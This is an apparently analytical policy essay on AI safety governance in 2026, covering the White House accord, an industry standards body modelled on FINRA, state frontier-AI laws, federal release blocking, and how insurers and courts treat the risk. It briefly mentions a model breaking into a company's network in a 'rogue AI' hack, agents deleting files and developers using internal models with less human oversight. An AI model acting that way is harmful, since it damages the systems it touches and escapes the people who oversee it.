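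The change is also hard to reconcile with the commitment Anthropic and 19 other companies made in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't control. That was nominally the kind of joint commitment Anthropic said was missing, but each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them, so none could rely on the others to stop.

### The accord of September 2026

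On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six American companies signed a new voluntary agreement at the White House. News reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses another name for it, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". As Mascellino describes them, its four points ask each company for layers of control:

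1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it follows its developer's intentions, during training as well as after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure its models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
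4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord's four steps closely resemble the way a listed company checks its accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. But the accord has no equivalent of the long published set of accounting rules that auditors of American listed companies apply, or of the government agency that can punish those companies for false accounts. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they left open the possibility that the four steps could one day become law.

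Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed at Seoul and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. No foreign developer signed either, so the accord did not reassure companies worried about Chinese competition.

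Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies already did, or had already promised, some of what is in the accord. It may have changed little for the companies with the best frameworks. xAI and Meta took on more, and getting them to accept any outside audit was progress. As written, the accord also goes further than the Seoul commitments because it has someone other than the developer judge the controls.

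Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) was more favourable and saw a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though questions remained open. Among the participants, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

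### The dates agreed in December

The accord set no dates. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in mid-October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It told developers to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed to the following dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

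| Date | What each company will do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

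Firm dates are an improvement because outsiders can soon see whether a company has met them. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that a company that misses a date faces no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that falsely announced an auditor, but a company that openly missed the deadline would not have misled anyone.

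The order of the dates is also a problem, because each company hires its auditor a month before it must have any minimum standards for the auditor to check. Those standards are internal, so six companies may end up with six sets, some much easier to meet than others. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness. A company could also meet the December date by hiring a firm that will see only documents the company selects. That would be the lowest level of assurance on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

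What the six companies let their auditors see, and whether anyone publishes the findings, will therefore matter more than whether all six have signed a contract by December 31.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a body of their own that would, among other things, set a common standard for those auditors. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working on it. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees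 American brokers.

Most public information about the plan comes from unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* on September 24. According to 李's detailed Chinese-language summary in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Authority would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and set qualifications for independent auditors.

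In September, the working group was still discussing whether the Authority should test models itself. The government's centre at NIST already does some testing, but several members thought it lacked the resources. Nobody had settled how the two would divide the work. The Authority would define which models count as "frontier" and so fall under its standards. The founders did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though a sufficiently capable model could bring them in later. According to 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, the standards would be voluntary. Stan reports that the plan's enforcement powers had not been set out.

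李 relays that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI first wanted federal backing, but that the prospect of it ended after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government went any further. That condition is difficult to meet because the industry includes the companies that objected to federal backing.

Zuckerberg and Huang then became the main promoters of the September accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported Zuckerberg's role. According to The Next Web, he circulated a draft before the White House lunch while Huang gathered support among the guests. The two men may simply have preferred a company's own controls to a new regulator. The text that all six could sign lacked the common tests and central body that the three-company plan was meant to provide.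 Agreement broadened as the requirements weakened, which often happens when a group needs the consent of its most reluctant member.

Some critics of the Authority want more regulation, and others fear the Authority will shut them out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who writes them and whose interests they protect. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation without solving the problem.

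The Authority's founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They don't appear to have announced a launch by early December. Under the accord, six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, have meanwhile promised to develop standards together. It isn't clear how that work would fit with the Authority's.

### How far the Authority resembles FINRA

FINRA is a private organisation funded by its industry, and its staff understand the business they regulate. Hassabis presumably had these features in mind, but FINRA's power comes from the government. Under federal securities law, a firm that wants to sell securities to the American public generally has to join. FINRA writes conduct rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them, and can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn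 its penalties.

| | FINRA | The Authority, as planned in September | The IETF, or ISO and IEC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a company stay out? | Not if it sells securities to the public | Apparently yes | Yes |
| Who can object to a draft rule? | Anyone, when the SEC asks for comments | Undecided | Anyone at the IETF, and national bodies at ISO and IEC |
| Who checks compliance? | FINRA's examiners | Approved auditors, and possibly its own testers | Separate certifiers, or nobody |
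| What can it do to a violator? | Fine, suspend or ban, subject to SEC review | Undecided | Nothing |

A broker that FINRA expels loses its business, but a developer that left the Authority could release its next model the following day. The Authority would also have a financial reason not to expel a founder. If three founders paid equal shares of its budget, expelling one would cost it a third of its income, whereas losing one small broker barely affects FINRA's income.

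The Authority couldn't easily acquire FINRA's powers by agreement, either. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that even FINRA probably can't lawfully expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. The court was concerned about private organisations using government power without government supervision. If Congress gave an AI body the power to exclude developers, it would probably need to have a public agency supervise that body. FINRA therefore works because of the kind of government backing that was lost in the summer.

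The Authority also differs from an open consensus body. Three companies can move faster than 30 national delegations, and the people writing a test would also have to run it, so the founders would be more likely to follow the result. But Cohere could expect the IETF to answer a technical objection, and couldn't expect that from the Authority, since it isn't a member. The founders could partly fix this by publishing drafts and replying to comments without giving every commenter a vote. They could also copy FINRA's rule that governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it.

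### A standard that rivals adopted in months

Safety agreements have moved slowly, but AI developers can adopt a common standard within months. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a way of connecting AI models to outside tools such as a calendar or a company database. OpenAI announced support for it four months later, and Google followed two weeks after that. Microsoft built it into its products in spring 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. OpenAI co-founded the new foundation, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon supported it. By then Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers.

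Under MCP, whoever runs a tool sets up a small server that lists what the tool can do. An AI application reads the list and passes it to the model. When the model chooses an action, the application sends the request to the server and returns the result. Before MCP, each tool needed a separate connector for each model, so five models and 1,000 tools could require 5,000 connectors. With MCP, five applications and 1,000 tools each need to support the protocol once, for a total of 1,005 implementations.

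Every developer that adopted the protocol gained immediately. OpenAI's adoption let ChatGPT use tools that people had built for Claude. Anthropic gained too, because toolmakers had more reason to write servers once several large companies supported them. A company that refused would have had a less useful product. In the adoption model's terms, the benefit exceeded the cost for each developer, so no penalty or joint promise was needed.

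MCP's adoption shows that developers will use a rival's design and can do so without waiting years for a committee, which rules out some explanations for the slow progress on safety. But it is almost no evidence of whether they would accept a month of testing, which makes no product more useful and hurts a company most when its rivals don't do it. Roberts and Ziosi's distinction between standards for interoperability and standards that limit harm to others predicts both MCP's adoption and the slow progress on safety.

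The protocol's own security measures were adopted more slowly. Its first version had no standard way for a remote server to check who was connecting. A revision in March 2025 added one but left it optional. That July, the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers exposed on the internet and examined 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools without requiring a login.

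## Who could refuse AI models that do not meet a standard?

Browser makers could retire old encryption because their software stood between every website and its visitors. Nobody has quite that position in AI, because a developer can sell a model through its own website, through another company's cloud service or inside a product. It can also use the model for months without selling it.

The browser makers could easily detect old versions of TLS and had little to lose by blocking them, and only four companies had to agree. The table below compares them on these points with those who might refuse an AI model that fails a safety standard.

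| Who might refuse | Can it detect a failure cheaply? | Can it refuse? | Does refusal cost it little? | Are there few enough to act together? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser makers, for TLS | Yes, by connecting | Yes | Yes, once most sites had upgraded | Yes, four |
| US states | Partly, from developers' reports and, in Illinois from 2028, audits | Not on safety grounds under current laws | No, at least for California, where most of the developers are | Yes, three have laws |
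| US federal government | Partly, by testing models before release | Yes, as it showed in June 2026 | No, because it wants American companies to lead | Yes, it is a single government |
| Large customers | No, they depend on the seller or an auditor | Yes, by buying something else | No, if the model is the best one available | No, apart from governments |
| Cloud platforms | No | Yes, by not listing the model | No, they lose sales and may own part of the developer | Yes, but antitrust law limits what they can agree |
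| Insurers | No, they depend on the applicant or an auditor | Yes, but a developer can go without cover | Fairly little | Perhaps |

The first question is the hardest for all of them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. They also describe a disagreement about doubtful results. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He wants tests that would persuade almost anyone, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who campaign for strict limits on AI, want the developer to provide positive evidence of safety instead.

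A gatekeeper has to decide who has the burden of proof, because many results will be inconclusive. Most models with inconclusive results will be released if the gatekeeper has to prove danger, but most will be held back if the developer has to prove safety. The browser makers never faced this choice, because they could tell for certain whether a server supported TLS 1.2.

### State laws hold developers to their own promises

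California's *SB 53* (2025) requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A company could probably satisfy this clause by writing that it had studied ISO/IEC 42001 and preferred its own methods.

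But the law also requires the company to comply with its framework. If the company writes there that it follows a particular test standard, following that voluntary standard becomes a legal duty, and the attorney general can sue if the company departs from it. A standard can therefore gain legal force in California without a legislator choosing it. However, this gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep firm references to standards out of the framework.

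The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" is also broad. It may cover both guidance from a club such as the Frontier Model Forum and standards from an open body, so the law does little to favour the open body's fairer process.

Federal guidance can become binding more directly, through state law. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal document on incident reporting if the document's requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's requirements, but a developer that makes this choice and fails to meet the document's requirements breaks state law. NIST's incident response practices could become binding this way if NIST made them specific enough.

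The penalties are small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but does not let the state block a release. In the earlier example with invented figures, a developer gained $250 million by skipping a month of tests. It would keep $249 million of that after paying the maximum fine. A developer can also weaken its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

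New York and Illinois built on California's law. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, which is the amended New York text, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Illinois dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
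| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits from January 1, 2028 |
| What the framework must explain about standards | How the developer "approaches" incorporating them | "In detail" how it "handles" incorporating them | How it incorporates them |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

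New York's wording is a little stronger because it asks for detail, which a single vague sentence would hardly provide. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new state office can make rules under the act. That power may matter more than the wording.

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of the office's costs. This resembles a power to refuse, but the statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company with a dangerous model can still meet the condition by filing correctly and paying.

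The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed was closer to what browsers did. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says this version required companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amended act replaced that requirement with duties to disclose and report. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

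### What the Illinois auditor adds

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York had no clear way to verify that a developer was following its own framework. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* describes California's SB 53 as empowering government bodies to check companies' claims, but the law's text supports Akerman. California receives summaries and incident reports and can sue over false statements, but SB 53 gives its officials no general right to inspect a developer's records.

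The Illinois auditor will assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examine its internal controls and identify any material departures. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the full report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The audit can therefore expose a missing test, but it can't stop the release or make up for a framework that never included the test.

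The audit duty still creates demand for standards bodies' work. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but few exist for frontier AI. Someone will have to specify how an auditor should check a hacking test or a security claim before the first audits in 2028.

### California plans to go further

The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so they do not cover a developer whose models reach the same ability with less computation. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition.

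The law also did not cover an important early case, the OpenAI hack of 2026. Scott Wiener, the law's author, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The hack was probably not covered because most types of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, and a model can break into a company's network without reaching either threshold.

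*Trust but Verify* therefore recommends that California ensure developers report enough about serious incidents and strengthen the limited supply of people who can evaluate models. One of the report's writers now works at the state office that receives the incident reports, and another works at Anthropic.

In September 2026 California passed two laws to build up that supply. SB 813 creates a system for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The final text gives the state until 2028 to write the criteria, which must take existing standards into account (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Working groups that help identify standards must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI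 companies. An auditor may take money from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.

The second law, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting audits under state law after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be creating its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed. The objection has some merit, but SB 813 partly addresses it by requiring the state to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable.

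*SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier draft of the bill that would have had a state commission publish both a minimum standard and a more demanding one for AI systems. The final law instead leaves the choice of methods largely to the auditors who apply for designation, subject to the state's approval.

On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended filling most of these gaps. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. If legislators agreed, California's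 power to refuse AI models would resemble the browsers' power. These are still recommendations, and Newsom's term ends in January.

Not everybody wants states to go this far. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. ARI replies, in effect, that the law need not contain the details. An agency could start a formal process to set standards, draw on the best industry commitments and hold companies to the result. This would suit standards bodies, which could supply and revise the technical content.

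### The federal government can stop a release

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the federal Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Yet a June executive order had described early government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

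The White House has also influenced who may test a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a September Politico report that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the UK's institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

These episodes show that a government can do to a developer roughly what browsers did to websites, and faster. But the browsers enforced a rule that anyone could read, whereas The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. If a developer doesn't know what it must show, a refusal can delay its model while leaving it and its rivals unsure which tests to run. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the government refused a model for safety reasons or for trade or political ones.

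A published standard could help because officials would have to explain themselves if they departed from it, and a company could prepare for a review months in advance. The government could keep the most sensitive test questions secret while publishing the method and the threshold.

The MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills are still proposals, so they don't yet give anyone the power to refuse a model. The effect of any federal law would depend on who writes the standard, whether an outside verifier checks compliance, and whether an agency can block a release when the verifier reports a failure. A law that didn't let an agency block releases would leave developers with much the same choice as SB 53 does. It might even leave the public with less protection, since federal law can override the state laws.

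Some developers have asked for binding rules. The California committee's analysis quotes a June essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. He wanted the government to block or reverse releases that fail high safety standards, using the aircraft regulator as a model. Xinhua reports that OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. These statements fit the idea that some developers would accept costly tests if their rivals had to run them too. But such statements are easy to make while Congress shows little sign of acting, and large companies can afford compliance better than small ones.

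### Customers and public buyers

Customers can refuse to buy a model, but they usually have little reason to refuse one because it has dangerous capabilities. Suppose a bank uses a model to answer its customers' questions. The bank will want accurate answers and protection for its data. If a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack on a hospital, the bank loses nothing. Refusing the model would mean giving up a useful product without preventing the attack.

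The Bloomberg Government opinion article *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* expects that companies deploying frontier models will have to identify and report signs of risk. Their reports would be useful because these companies see how a model behaves in practice. But a duty to report problems would not require them to stop using the model.

Governments have a better reason to refuse, because they are responsible for public safety as well as their own purchases. California already requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A public buyer can therefore set conditions for AI companies, but California's mostly concern the treatment of residents and aren't evidence that it has refused a model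 over a dangerous-capability test. The state has also given its agencies access to Anthropic's Claude.

The NSA's purchasing rule for post-quantum cryptography sets a stronger condition by requiring suppliers to use algorithms from a published list. A government could similarly require a recent audit against a named test standard for any frontier model it buys, and reserve the right to cancel the contract if the developer stopped testing. Developers with large government contracts would then have to decide whether skipping the tests was worth risking those contracts.

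Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that, as a first step, Britain's AI Security Institute help set requirements for evaluating models used in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify firms to do the evaluations. Government departments could then choose evaluators from a known list. This would make it easier to check models, but someone would still have to bar departments from buying models that fail.

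### Cloud platforms

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their cloud platforms. Each could require a current test report before listing a model, just as app stores set conditions for apps. There are few such platforms, and many businesses prefer to buy AI from the cloud company they already use.

A cloud company can see how much computing power a customer rents, so it can notice a large training run, but it needs the developer's help to find out whether the resulting model has passed a safety test. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Google, Meta and xAI have their own large data centres, so refusing to rent them computers would achieve little.

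The platforms also have much to lose. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. Google would also be judging models that compete with its own. If one platform refused a popular model, customers could get it from another platform or directly from the developer. If all three refused it together, the developer could bring an antitrust claim like the one over the gas burner. A law requiring platforms to check for an audit report would mostly remove both problems, though the platforms would then be enforcing the government's decision rather than their own.

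### Insurers

An insurer would have a direct financial interest in whether a developer was careful. It could charge less for a model tested to a good standard, or refuse to cover one that wasn't. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on research into nuclear power in which insurers, credit rating agencies and courts considered how well an operator was governed, as well as whether it met the legal minimum. Judges, lawyers and insurers told the researchers that thorough records could reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get.

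When possible losses far exceed an insurance policy's limit, the discount an insurer can offer for safety testing may cover little of the cost. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $200 billion in damage, and a $50 million round of testing would lead to changes that halve that chance. The tests would prevent $100 million of expected damage, so they are worth running. But if the policy pays out at most $2 billion, they would reduce the insurer's expected payout by only $1 million. The insurer could therefore offer a discount of at most about $1 million, a fiftieth of the cost of the tests.

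Insurance works better for frequent, smaller losses, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. Insurers could also learn from those claims which safeguards work. The US nuclear industry needed a special law for rare disasters, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps operators' liability for accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues think that a liability cap could reward AI developers for adopting rigorous standards, but they acknowledge that a cap does not limit the harm itself.

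Neither SB 53 nor the New York act requires developers to buy insurance. A company that disliked an insurer's conditions could go uninsured, pay for small accidents itself, and accept the risk of large ones.

### How a standard could count in court

Courts can make a developer pay damages after a model causes harm, though they don't normally approve models before release. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. If a published standard called for five attempts at each hacking task and the developer allowed one, a lawyer could cite the difference as evidence that the developer didn't take reasonable care.

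Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. Their main legal example is a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none. The court had compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost. In the invented figures above, a $50 million round of tests prevents $100 million of expected damage. A court using similar reasoning could find a developer careless for skipping the tests, even if every rival skipped them too.

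The tugboat case also shows why following a standard need not be a full defence. Common practice can be careless, and so can a standard that records it. If compliance were a full defence, developers could help write a weak test and so limit what they owed to people their models harmed. AI standards may also go out of date within months, and a developer may know of a danger that the drafters never considered.

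If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 treats an audit performed under an identified standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to comply with a standard doesn't establish liability by itself. The law firm Pillsbury had suggested that the 2025 version of the bill might give certified developers an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the rest of it is proved. That would have given developers a much stronger reason to seek certification, but it would also have made the outcome of lawsuits depend heavily on auditors that the developers pay and on standards that barely exist yet. The final wording seems the better choice for now, though it probably means fewer developers will seek certification.

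The Illinois audits will give courts more evidence. Cooley warns companies that audit findings may become relevant in litigation and advises them to review how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to the audit. The prospect of a lawsuit could lead a developer to fix problems before the audit, but it could also make staff reluctant to put doubts in writing.

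The threat of damages has other limits. A plaintiff may struggle to prove that a particular model, rather than freely available information, made an attack possible. No developer could pay for the worst disasters. New York's act creates no private right to sue over violations, but it leaves claims under other laws intact, so an injured person could still sue for negligence and cite the standard.

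### What a refusal would miss

Refusing to list or buy a model has no effect while the developer uses it only inside the company. Kierans and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers may keep their most advanced systems internal for long periods and use them to build the next generation with less and less human oversight. Regulators might never see those models. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have similar rules. But developers write the summaries themselves, and California's are exempt from public records requests. California's November recommendations would go further by having independent testing start during training.

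Once people have downloaded a model's openly released weights, no government can recall every copy or shut the model down on computers it can't find. Cloud platforms can still refuse to host the model, just as browsers could protect their users by refusing to connect to old servers they couldn't update. That would keep the model out of many businesses, but it would do little about a criminal with enough hardware to run it at home. The best time to refuse an open model is therefore before release, and a standard could reasonably require more testing of open weights because nobody can reverse the release. SB 53's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying, so the duty to publish test results also applies to covered open models.

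Developers in other countries can also escape some refusals. New York's act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state, so having headquarters abroad doesn't exempt a company that sells there. But most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a smaller foreign developer could have a very capable model and avoid most of them. Blocking sales in New York also wouldn't stop someone elsewhere from using the model to attack a New York hospital.

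Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would audit models, security and governance above a threshold of training computation, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Other treaty proposals they review set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The UK institute's 17 days without access suggest that such a network might be fragile. Countries that agreed could still refuse models together without waiting for the rest, and most commercial developers would value access to their markets.

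The gatekeeper may also benefit from the model it is supposed to refuse. Cloud companies earn money from each use, California collects taxes from its AI companies, and the federal government sees American models as a strategic advantage. The browser makers had conflicts of interest too, but weak encryption endangered their own users, who could switch to another browser. A victim of an AI-assisted attack may never have been a customer of the company that sold the model.

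This conflict would be smaller if an accredited auditor, rather than the cloud platform or government buyer, decided whether a developer had met a published standard. The platform or buyer would then have to act on the auditor's report, even if it stood to lose by refusing the model.
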